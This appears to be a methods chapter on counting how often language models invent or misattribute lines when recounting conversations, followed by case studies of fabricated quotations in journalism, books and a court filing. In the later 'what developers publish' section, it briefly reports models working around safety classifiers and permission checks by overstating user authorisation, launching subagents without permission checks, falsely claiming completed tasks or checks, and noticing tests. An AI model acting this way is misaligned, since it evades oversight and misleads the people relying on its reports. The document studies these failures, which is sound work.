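Checking a model's account of a conversation against the log can show whether that account is accurate, but not how often models make this mistake. Users' complaints don't show this either, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong. To get a rate, a researcher has to count both the errors and the places where an error could have occurred, using rules written before the counting starts.

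### What to count

Suppose a model writes 200 accounts, each from a different log, and attributes a total of 2,000 messages to users. Nine of those messages are inserted prompts, spread across six accounts. An editor deciding whether to trust a whole account needs the rate per account, which is 3 per cent. Someone who wants to quote a single line needs the rate per user message, which is 0.45 per cent.

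Live sessions vary more in length than accounts do. A model has far more chances to write the user's lines in a four-day session than in a four-minute one, so it helps to report errors per 1,000 model replies as well as per session.

The right denominator also depends on the error. For example, an account can't contain a false denial unless it states that something didn't happen. A coding guide for the five error types might look like this:

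| Error | Count it when | Divide by | Don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted prompt | A user message in the account has no counterpart in the log | User messages in the account | One real message split into two |
| Misattribution | The log has the words under another speaker | Statements with a named speaker | A speaker who repeats the other's words in the log |
| Tidying | The account changes a real message's wording, order or content | Messages with a counterpart in the log | Corrected spelling, if the instruction asked for it |
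| Invented action or event | Nothing in the log supports the report | Actions and events in the account | Events the author learned about elsewhere |
| Denial | The log contains what the account denies | Statements that something didn't happen | An omission |

The guide also needs rules for borderline cases. In the exchange about the rented flat, the user wrote "ok but can i paint it", and the tidied version replaced this with "What happens if I paint without permission?" One coder might call this tidying because a real message stood in the same place, while another might call it an inserted prompt because the user never asked that question. A workable rule is to count the new message as an inserted prompt whenever an answer to the real message wouldn't answer it.

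Coders should also record whether each error changes what a reader would conclude. If a missing comma and a missing "not" both count as one tidying error, the rate will be high and of little use to an editor.

### Three designs

Researchers need a sample of real sessions to measure how often an error occurs in ordinary use. A company could draw a random sample of its own sessions, or researchers could ask users to donate theirs. The results would apply only to the people and products in the sample, and people who donate their chats may differ from people who don't. Those coding the sessions for errors also need the raw requests and replies, because the harness may have mislabeled a line.

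Rare errors make this expensive. If one session in 1,000 contains an inserted prompt, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. Researchers can look harder where they expect trouble, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose 2 per cent of sessions include a cancelled tool call. The researchers read 500 of those and find 20 with an inserted prompt, then read 500 others and find one. Pooling the two groups gives 2.1 per cent. Weighting each group by its share of all sessions gives

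0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.28%

The pooled figure is more than seven times too high.

Real sessions also can't easily show why the error occurs, because sessions with cancelled tool calls may be longer and harder in other ways.

In a second design, the researchers give the model a log they already have and ask it to write an account. They know exactly what the account should contain, so in principle they can detect every error. They can give several models the same logs, or change only the instruction, from "correct the spelling" to "make it flow". They can also compare accounts written from the full log with accounts written after compaction. The logs should include hesitations, repeated questions and changes of mind, since a neat log gives the model little to tidy. The resulting error rate applies only to the chosen tasks and doesn't show how often people ask for such accounts or correct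 them before publication.

The best way to test whether a gap in the conversation causes these errors is to create one deliberately. For the commit cases, researchers could replay a session several hundred times with the background notice and several hundred times without it. They could do the same with an empty input, a missing turn or a cancelled tool result.

A test with a planted gap measures only how often that gap leads a model to insert a prompt. Multiplying this rate by the share of sessions in a sample of real logs that contain such a gap gives a rough estimate for ordinary use. If 10 per cent of sessions contain such a gap and 3 per cent of gaps lead to an inserted prompt, about 0.3 per cent of sessions would contain a prompt inserted for this reason. This assumes that models behave the same way in planted and natural gaps, which is becoming less certain. Help Net Security's *Claude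 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A message that stops mid-sentence could easily look like a test, so a planted gap should resemble one from a real log as closely as possible.

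### From a count to a rate

Six accounts with an inserted prompt out of 200 give a rate of 3 per cent, but another 200 accounts might contain three or ten. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For rare errors, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of accounts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, this becomes

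(0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192

which gives about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. The true rate could therefore plausibly be less than half the observed rate, or more than double.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6 to 5.4 per cent for the same data. If the sample contains no errors, the part after the ± sign is zero, so the formula wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

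Finding no errors in 300 accounts doesn't mean the rate is zero. The upper bound is the rate at which 300 clean accounts in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If researchers check n accounts and find no invented prompts, 3/n is a good shortcut for the upper bound on the true rate. For 300 accounts, the bound is about 1 per cent. Someone who writes "we found no invented prompts" should therefore add "in 300 accounts, so the rate is probably below 1 per cent".

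A study comparing two models needs roughly 1,500 separate accounts from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3 per cent and 1.5 per cent.

These formulas also assume that each observation is independent. Turns from one conversation usually aren't, because they share a user, a topic and a context window, and an error in one turn can lead to another. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

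design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns from each conversation and ρ is the correlation between turns from the same conversation. If researchers code 20 turns from each of ten conversations and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 turns then provide as much information as about 69 independent turns (200/2.9). If six of the 200 turns contain errors, the confidence interval for the error rate widens from 1.4–6.4 per cent to about 0.8–10 per cent.

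If the same 200 turns came from 100 conversations, two from each, the design effect would be only 1.1, and they would provide as much information as about 182 independent turns. Coding a few turns from many conversations is therefore usually better than coding many turns from a few. But coders may still have to read a whole conversation to understand two turns of it, which reduces the benefit. The same correction applies if a model writes 20 accounts of one log.

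### Checking the coders

Two people should code each account independently, without knowing which model wrote it, which instruction the model received or which result the researchers expect. A coder who expects the cheaper model to do worse may count a rewritten question as an inserted prompt when that model wrote it, but as harmless tidying when another model did. Hiding the model's name helps, although an experienced coder may still recognise its style.

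With rare errors, simple agreement is misleading. Suppose two coders read 200 accounts. Both find an inserted prompt in the same four, the first coder flags two more, and the second flags three others. They agree on 195 accounts, or 97.5 per cent. But coders who flagged the same numbers at random would agree about 93.7 per cent of the time, because nearly every account is clean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

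κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.975 − 0.937) / (1 − 0.937) ≈ 0.60

The two coders agreed on only four of the nine accounts that either of them flagged. They should discuss the other five, improve the guide and, if the rule has changed, recode the earlier accounts. The original codes should stay in the published data, because readers can't tell from the final ones how difficult the decisions were.

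Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) tested how well ChatGPT could label chatbot behaviours that people had coded by hand, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*. One of the nine behaviours was a bot contradicting or misremembering something the user had said earlier. They used 108 of 400 conversations between university students and four chatbots for the comparison, with 1,634 bot replies, each coded twice. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, often did better than classifiers built for a single behaviour, but it fell short of the human coders. There was no specialised classifier for misremembering the user.

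Some of what Finch and colleagues learned about instructions may stay useful longer than their result. The instructions written for people didn't suit the model, and the examples that helped people made it less accurate. When it had to code every reply in a whole conversation at once, it often skipped some, so they gave it one reply at a time, with the conversation up to that point. They also set the randomness to zero, because at higher settings the same input could get different codes.

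Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a newer grader still needs its own check against human codes. Suppose a grader finds 90 per cent of the accounts with an inserted prompt and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones. In 1,000 accounts with a true rate of 3 per cent, it will flag 27 of the 30 bad accounts and about 19 of the 970 good ones. The apparent rate is 4.6 per cent, and about four in ten of the flags are false alarms. If the researchers know both error rates, they can correct the result:

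true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.03

Accuracy alone won't reveal a bad grader. One that never flags anything would be right about 97 per cent of these accounts.

The detection rate is the harder of the two to measure. Checking the flagged accounts by hand finds the false alarms but none of the misses. In this example, the 954 unflagged accounts contain three misses, and a random sample of 200 has about an even chance of including none of them. One solution is to add invented prompts to accurate accounts by hand and see how many the grader finds. These added prompts may be easier to spot than a model's own inventions, so it's better to also include real inventions from earlier studies.

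### What to report

A rate is hard to interpret or reproduce without the conditions behind it. At a minimum, a study should give:

- the exact model version, and the name and version of the harness (Anthropic changed Claude Code's background notices in July 2026, so sessions from before and after may not be comparable)
- whether memory was on, and what the saved notes contained
- when compaction took place, with the summary it produced
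- every prompt, including the system prompt and the instruction for the account
- the number of runs, and the reason for leaving any out
- the coding guide, both sets of codes, and the full logs and accounts

If the logs contain private conversations, the researchers can share redacted copies or let other researchers read the originals under an agreement. Publishing only the striking examples isn't enough, because readers can't recalculate the error rate from them.

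### What existing tests of recall measure

In *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether voice models could answer questions about a conversation they had just heard. Their benchmark, ContextDialog, contains 653 recorded conversations, averaging about 11 turns each, and 2,612 spoken questions about them.

GPT-4o wrote the questions from the transcripts, using only information that appeared once. A second model, o1-mini, then checked that each question could not be answered from the conversation before the relevant line, but could be answered once that line was included and from the whole conversation. A question that could be answered by guessing would fail the first of these checks. Anyone who writes questions about a known log could use the same procedure.

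GPT-4o-mini graded the spoken answers on a five-point scale, after another program had transcribed them. Kim and colleagues compared each voice model with a text model from the same family:

| Voice model | Questions about the user's lines | Questions about the system's lines | Text model, user's lines | Text model, system's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 1.94 | 2.76 | 4.30 | 3.90 |
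| Lyra | 2.51 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.73 | 2.28 | 4.26 | 3.81 |
| MiniCPM-o | 2.44 | 2.84 | 4.28 | 3.84 |

All four voice models did worse on the user's words than on their own. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such models write text alongside their own speech and can use it later, but have only the audio of the user. When a model like this gives an account of a voice chat, the user's side deserves the closer check.

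Some of the lost points are due to problems with speech rather than memory. MiniCPM-o's overall score rose from 2.64 to 3.58 when GPT-4o-mini graded the text the model had produced alongside its speech. A study of recall should therefore grade text and speech separately.

Searching the conversation for a relevant line and adding it to the model's input didn't help much either. The search ranked the right line first only 58 per cent of the time. Supplying the correct line improved three of the four models, but an unrelated line made all four worse, with Lyra's score dropping from 2.83 to 1.96. A memory feature that retrieves the wrong turn can therefore be worse than no memory feature, which is another reason to report the memory setting.

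Several of the wrong answers included facts that nobody had mentioned. In one conversation, a speaker said that *The Lion King* had been dubbed into Zulu, and a different film was described as the first shot in digital IMAX. When asked about the IMAX film, the model named *The Lion King* and added that it came out in 1994, a date nobody had given. In another conversation, the user asked which song he had mentioned as Oklahoma's state rock song. He had named "Do You Realize?" by the Flaming Lips, but the model attributed "Oklahoma!" to him and added a songwriter and a year of adoption, which made the answer sound well researched.

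Kim and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them, and the scores can't show how often they occur. The grader mainly checked for the key information from the correct answer, and its instructions were lenient about extra remarks such as greetings. An answer with the right film and an invented date might still score well, while "I don't remember that" would score badly even though it invents nothing.

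The benchmark also leaves out the material that is hardest to recount. Each fact appears only once, so there are no corrections or changes of mind. The "system" lines came from the recorded conversations, so the models were answering questions about replies they hadn't produced. The check on the grader is also limited. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4o's across 10,448 answers, but two models from the same company could make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with people would reveal.

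Newer tests cover other parts of the problem. In 2026, Dokme and Heck measured whether a model uses the user's current choice after it replaces an earlier one. Wang and colleagues plant turns in a conversation to test whether the model recognises text it didn't write. To measure errors in speaker attribution, a study of AI chats could adapt the error categories in *DIAL-SUMMER*.

### What developers publish

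Anthropic has its own planted-gap test, which it calls input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two kinds of prompt. Some refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. Others require a tool the model doesn't have.

Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 93.8 per cent of the prompts with missing material and 84.8 per cent of those with missing tools. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 35.1 per cent of the missing-tool prompts, and Opus 4.6 on 26.0 per cent. The earlier models often wrote out both a tool call and its result, as if a program had run. Users reported similar behaviour from Opus 4.8 with cancelled tool calls, though in those cases the tools existed. The summary is second-hand, so the figures are best cited from the section on input hallucinations in Anthropic's card.

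Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit that scores a model's behaviour over many test conversations. *Overview*, from the same outside guide, reports about 30 measures and 2,300 sessions for Mythos Preview. *Section 4a* lists large reductions in important omissions, invented inputs and misleading claims about the model's actions. If one of these errors never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.13 per cent, but that would apply to Anthropic's test scenarios, not to ordinary use.

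Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim that it had finished a task. But on factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A score for factual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will invent part of a conversation.

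The same card reports that when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with some even rarer cases in which the model launched subagents without permission checks, these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. The rate depends heavily on whether incidents are counted per completion or per session. If a session has 100 completions and each incident falls in a different session, 0.01 per cent of completions is 1 per cent of sessions. The figure also combines several behaviours, so it doesn't show how often the model made false claims about authorisation.

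System cards also describe individual failures. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, discusses a case where Claude said it was watching proposed code changes when it wasn't. In another, it falsely claimed to have checked which model was associated with a transcript, which is a particular problem for someone trying to authenticate a chat. These cases confirm that the errors occur, but we can't calculate a rate from them without a denominator.

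None of these figures measures how often models insert invented prompts when they recount a conversation. The input test comes closest, but it gives the model incomplete material, whereas a model recounting a conversation may invent a question even when the full log is in its context window. Hallucination scores in OpenAI's and Google's system cards are also relevant only if the test compares what the model wrote with a known conversation.

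### When the conversation is an interview

Researchers who study people can also encounter these errors, because many now use models to transcribe, summarise or code interviews, and a line the model invents can become part of the evidence.

Suppose a researcher interviewing tenants asks one of them, "How do you find the flat?" and he answers, "Cold, mostly." A model cleaning up the transcript changes her question to "Is the heating adequate?" If the study compares prompted and unprompted complaints, his will be wrongly counted as prompted.

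Transcription errors can also bias a comparison between groups. Long pauses seem to make speech recognition software more likely to invent text. If one group of interviewees pauses more than another, the software may add more text to that group's transcripts, and the researcher may mistake the result for a real difference between the groups.

Coding by theme carries a different risk, because asking for a supporting quotation can prompt the model to invent one, much as a planted gap can. Suppose two of the 40 tenants mention damp, and the researcher asks a model to quote what each tenant said about it. If the model invents a quotation in 3 per cent of the 38 interviews that never mention damp, it will add about one false case on average, raising the recorded count from two to three. The same error rate would hardly affect a theme that 35 tenants had raised, so rare themes need the most careful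 checking.

The researcher can reduce these risks by keeping the recording, the raw transcript, the cleaned transcript and the codes as separate files, and linking each quotation to a time in the recording. The instructions should allow "not mentioned" as an answer. Human coders should then code a random sample of interviews from the audio, without seeing the model's codes. If they work from the model's summary, they can confirm that the codes match it, but they may never find out that a tenant didn't say what the summary attributes to him.

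## How publishers missed invented quotations, and what to disclose and correct

Journalists, lawyers and book editors have let text that a model invented into print, and some have explained how they missed it. The cases here concern outside sources, including a blog post, reports, books and an academic article. None involves a model reporting its own conversation, so we can't use them to tell how often that goes wrong. We can still learn from them what reviewers look for, because each time somebody could have compared the words with the source and either didn't or missed the difference.

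### A blog post at Ars Technica

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website, and he described what happened on his own blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the incident on 13 February.

The Ars Technica article quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written, attributing them to his blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one, in which he supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) asked Ars for a correction. His blog blocks AI scrapers, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and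 made up plausible quotations instead.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, gave a different explanation. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* excerpts his statement. In it, he says he asked an experimental tool built on Claude Code to extract verbatim passages for his outline. The tool refused, and he believed this was because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He was working from bed with a fever, and didn't check the quotations in his notes against the blog before putting them in the draft.

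If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the post in its context window and changed the words when reproducing them, whereas Shambaugh's guess is that the model had no source. The chat log could show which is right, but the published explanation is Edwards's own.

The best time to check the quotations against the source was when they moved from the notes to the draft. The source was one web page, and searching it for any of the false sentences would have shown within seconds that the sentence wasn't there. After that, the quotations had a real person's name attached and sounded like something he might think, so an editor reading for sense and style had no reason to query them. Edwards said the second author, Kyle Orland, had no role in the error. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* asks whether Ars had any step for confirming quotations.

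Ken Fisher, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, retracted the article and apologised to Shambaugh. In his *Editor’s Note* (2026), dated 15 February, he called the quotations fabricated and the incident apparently isolated. He didn't identify the quotations, name the tool or explain how the fabrications got into the article. Readers had to get those details from Edwards's post on Bluesky. By 28 February, Edwards's staff biography was in the past tense, and Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the company had dismissed Edwards.

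### Summaries that became speech

Peter Vandermeersch was once editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. From October 2025 he wrote a newsletter about journalism. In March 2026, NRC reported that 15 of 53 pieces by him contained false quotations, including some that didn't appear in the publications he cited. According to Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. (Desmarais describes the 53 pieces as articles for two Mediahuis websites, while CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes them as posts on his Substack. It is safest to take the figure from NRC's own report.)

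In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool, and had worked from the summaries. He wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted, writing in CJR, doesn't accept this. The supposed quotation was about "immersive knowledge", and a long search turned up no remark that Vandermeersch could have been paraphrasing.

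The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. Either the models invented the quotations and Vandermeersch failed to verify them, or he turned indirect speech into direct speech himself, which would be a further failure. If he kept the summaries, they would show which happened, because they would contain the quotation marks only if the models had added them.

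Vandermeersch needed to open the original report each time he wanted to quote it. Menno van den Bos, the freelancer who uncovered the problem, did roughly that for one piece. He looked for eight quotations in the journalism project they supposedly came from, couldn't find them there or anywhere else, and contacted the people who ran it. Someone who read only the newsletter would have seen experts making sensible remarks about their own field. Vandermeersch had often warned colleagues about invented quotes, and he was probably right to call them "irresistible".

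### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI and truth, came out in May 2026 and had been on sale for five days when a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed. They went wrong in different ways:

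- The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never made the remark the book attributed to her.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations weren't in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited, and also got the science wrong.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview and not in the book he named.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second, "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value".

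To catch either the Broussard or the McIntyre error, a checker would have had to find the whole quotation in the source the book named. Broussard had said the words attributed to her, so asking her whether she said them wouldn't have exposed the error. A search for the first few words would have missed the McIntyre error. A specialist who reviewed the chapter might well have approved it too, since McIntyre told the newspaper that the ideas in the disputed quotations were in line with his work.

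In October, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) gave the final count as 26 faulty quotations. The manuscript had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors had challenged some of its citations and caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but some errors that read cleanly remained.

The number of tracked changes shows that people paid close attention to the sentences, but not whether anyone checked them against a source. Editors also tend to leave quotations alone because the words belong to another speaker, so they would more readily correct an awkward sentence of Rosenbaum's than one attributed to Swisher.

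Rosenbaum also believes that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. He doesn't show the before and after, but if it happened, checking each quotation when he first collected it wouldn't have caught the changes. Each quotation has to be compared with its source after the last edit, in the text that will go to print.

### A citation with the right page numbers

In Anthropic's case, the manual check did take place. Music publishers were suing the company over its use of lyrics to train Claude, and Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, submitted an expert declaration on 30 April 2025. Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, asked Claude to format the citation of an article that supported Chen's testimony. Dyos (2025) reports in *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source* that the resulting citation had the correct link, volume, page numbers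 and year, but a false author and title.

The publishers' lawyers accused Chen of citing an invented article. The article was real, as Anthropic explained in a court filing on 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025) covers the filing. Dukanovic said the firm's manual check had missed the citation error.

The error was easy to miss because anyone who followed the link would have reached a real publication that supported the point, and could reasonably have stopped there. To catch it, a checker had to compare the author and title in the citation with those on the publication itself. Formatting, like tidying a transcript, also sounds like a task that can't change the facts. A tidied AI conversation with the right date, model name and turn numbers could pass a similar check and still contain an invented question.

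People outside the organisation found the errors in all four cases. Shambaugh, Swisher and the others could also say that the words weren't theirs. A published AI conversation often lacks that protection, because the user may have written the article and asking the model afterwards establishes little. If nobody compares the article with the log before publication, it's quite possible that nobody will do so later.

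### Whether to post the log

Posting the full log lets readers check the quotations, the order of events and what the writer left out. Writers should normally post it when the conversation is the main evidence for a claim, as in nathell's commit case.

Publishers have good reasons not to post everything in a log, which may contain health details, passwords, or messages about people who never agreed to appear in it. They can remove these and mark each removal, preferably with a short description such as "[address removed]" rather than a blank. If the log can't go online at all, the publisher should state in the article who read it and whether they read all of it. A statement such as "Our editor compared every quotation with the complete export" is useful, unlike "we have seen the chat".

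The posted log should include the speaker labels, a note wherever the harness added text under the user's role, and the details saved with the log, such as the model version and date.

In his October article, Rosenbaum printed a one-sentence answer from ChatGPT, which he had asked to clarify OpenAI's position on truth. He attributed the answer to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". He doesn't give the exact question, the date or the model version, so readers can't tell what prompted the answer and could mistake it for a statement by the company.

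### Marking cuts and edits

Readers should be able to tell where the article differs from the log. An ellipsis can mark a cut inside a message. For whole turns, a note in brackets is clearer, such as "[Turns 3 to 6 omitted. The user describes the fault.]" A cut shouldn't make a reply appear to answer a different message. If the article skips from the user's question in turn 1 to the model's warning in turn 8, readers will assume that the question led to the warning.

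It's usually best to leave the user's spelling alone. Where a correction helps, one sentence at the top can disclose it: "We corrected spelling and changed nothing else." To make sure that's true, a person should make the corrections, or compare the text with the log after a model has made them. A writer who regenerated a reply should disclose how many versions there were and why they chose this one.

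Rewording a prompt is different from correcting its spelling. If the original is too confusing to print, the writer can paraphrase it without quotation marks, as in *He asked again whether he could paint the flat.* This is as short as a polished question and doesn't attribute wording to him that he didn't use.

### Who is the author

The person who takes responsibility for the article should have the byline, even if a model wrote most of it, because a model can't answer a complaint or decide to publish a correction. A note should describe the model's part in the work: "Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the replies. A different Claude session drafted the introduction. The reporter edited both." This is more informative than "written with the help of AI", which could mean anything from checking the spelling to writing the whole text.

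A byline doesn't show who checked the quotations. Ars's Shambaugh article had two authors, and by Edwards's account only one of them knew where the quotations came from. When publishing a chat, an editor should keep a record of who compared it with the log.

### What the written rules allow

News organisations differ in how much they let a model do. CJR's guide to writing newsroom rules reports that most newsrooms with AI policies ban using AI to write or make images, though many use it to analyse data. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is among the strictest, while Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows more. The Mediahuis rule comes from its chief executive's statement in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*, and the rule for the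 magazine Wired comes from a second-hand summary by AI Directory. The last column is an interpretation of how each rule would apply to an AI conversation that a model has tidied.

| Organisation | Rule | Could it publish the tidied version? |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | No AI-generated material unless it has a clear label and serves as a demonstration | Only as a labelled example |
| Wired | AI can't write published work | Probably not |
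| The Stanford Daily | No drafting or editing with AI, including Grammarly, and undisclosed AI text counts as plagiarism | No |
| Poynter | Journalists remain responsible and try to verify AI material | Yes, after checking the log |
| Mediahuis | Diligence, human oversight and transparency | Yes, with a check and a disclosure |

Readers who see "AI-generated" on a chat will apply the label to the chatbot's replies and assume that a person typed the questions, so the label is less helpful than it seems when the model has inserted a prompt. A rule for published conversations should therefore cover both the questions and the replies.

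Poynter's template also allows some chatbot responses to go out without prior human review, provided the tool has safeguards, uses verified training material and is regularly monitored. That may be acceptable for a service that answers readers' questions, but not for an account of a conversation, because reliable training material can't show what the user typed.

Scholarly journals have focused on authorship and disclosure. In 2023, *Nature* and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, ruled out listing a chatbot as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Both also told authors to disclose how they had used such tools. These rules change, so authors need to check the journal's current instructions.

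Disclosure doesn't verify quotations or references, and peer review usually doesn't either. According to De Groene Amsterdammer's *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026), dozens of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited publications that don't exist. Reviewers judge whether an argument holds up, so they can miss a false reference that looks suitable. A journal that publishes research on AI conversations should ask for the logs along with the manuscript.

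### Ban model-made quotations or check them?

One argument for a ban is that even Edwards, who covered AI for a living, and Vandermeersch, who advised newsrooms on it, made these mistakes. If they forgot to check, an ordinary reporter on a deadline will too. CJR cites the columnist Fintan O'Toole's view that there is effectively no "responsible use" of AI in this kind of journalism. A ban is also easy to explain and prevents arguments about how careful a reporter was.

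But Ars already had a ban, which Fisher's note describes as "not optional". The false quotations still got through because the rule only prohibited certain conduct, and nothing in the published account shows that anyone checked whether reporters complied. A ban also becomes harder to apply as ordinary spelling and grammar tools add language models, a problem Pixel Envy raises in arguing for better checks whatever software a reporter uses. The Stanford Daily bans those tools too, which is consistent but would be a lot to ask of a large newsroom.

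The argument for allowing models, with checks, is that they can find a passage in a long log faster than a person can. The reporter can then open that turn and copy the words directly from the log, so the article doesn't need to use the model's version of the quotation.

The most useful ban is narrow. It lets reporters use a model to help find a quotation, but the printed words must come from the source. This adds very little work for the reporter. Someone still has to compare the final text with the log, because a tired reporter could break the rule unnoticed.

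### Correction or retraction

An inserted prompt in a published conversation calls for a public correction even if every reply is accurate, because the prompt affects what the replies show. Silently changing the text isn't enough, since people may already have quoted the old version.

Whether to retract an article depends on how much of its argument still holds without the prompt. The publisher can correct an article that used the tidied chat about the rented flat to show what advice tenants get from chatbots, since the model did mention the deposit. But it should retract an article whose whole point is that a chatbot's warning talked a tenant out of painting, because the log doesn't show why he decided not to paint.

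Retraction is also right when nobody can establish what was said. According to AI Directory, Wired withdrew a published excerpt from Rosenbaum's book because the magazine was uncertain how he had written it. AI-detection tools had flagged the excerpt, but Wired acknowledged that such tools can be wrong. A missing log creates similar uncertainty about a conversation. If the writer can't produce the log and the article depends on the quotations, the publisher has no record from which to correct them.

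News organisations sometimes remove articles for breaking their AI rules even when no quotation is known to be false. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing. That may be a sensible way to enforce a policy, but the notice should specify whether the problem was the use of AI or factual errors, because readers who see only that an article broke the AI policy can't tell whether to stop believing it.

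A publisher should not remove a retracted article without leaving a notice in its place. 404 Media reports that Ars Technica pulled its article on the Friday it came out, and that the link led to an error page before the editor's note appeared. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* instead dates the removal to 15 February, when the note replaced the article. Between the removal 404 Media describes and the note, someone who had already repeated the quotations would have found no warning at the link.

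Prompt disclosure matters, but early statements about the extent of the problem are often wrong. Rosenbaum first acknowledged "a handful" of bad quotations, but the final number was 26. In a first notice, a publisher can state what it has checked so far and promise an update. Vandermeersch, by contrast, knew for months that some quotations were false and corrected nothing until NRC contacted him. The Irish Times argues that he had a clear duty to tell the editors of the Irish newspaper as soon as he knew.

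The New York Times published a better model for the notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced in May. The newspaper had presented an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. In its note, it explains where the words came from, says the reporter should have checked them, and replaces them with a real quotation from a speech. It also says that he didn't use the word "turncoats" in that speech, so readers know which claim to disregard.

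For an invented prompt, the notice should also give the real message and explain how the change affected the meaning of the reply. For the chat about the flat, it might read:

> Correction, 14 March: An earlier version of this article quoted a tenant asking a chatbot, "What happens if I paint without permission?" He actually wrote, "ok but can i paint it", and the chatbot brought up the risk to his deposit on its own. The earlier version also suggested that this warning made him choose a rug, but the log doesn't show why he chose it. Our reporter used a language model to tidy the transcript. The model added the question and changed his later message, and we didn't compare its version with the log before publishing on 9 March. We have restored the original messages, checked every other quotation against the log and found no other errors. The full log, without the tenant's name and address,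 is now at the end of the article.
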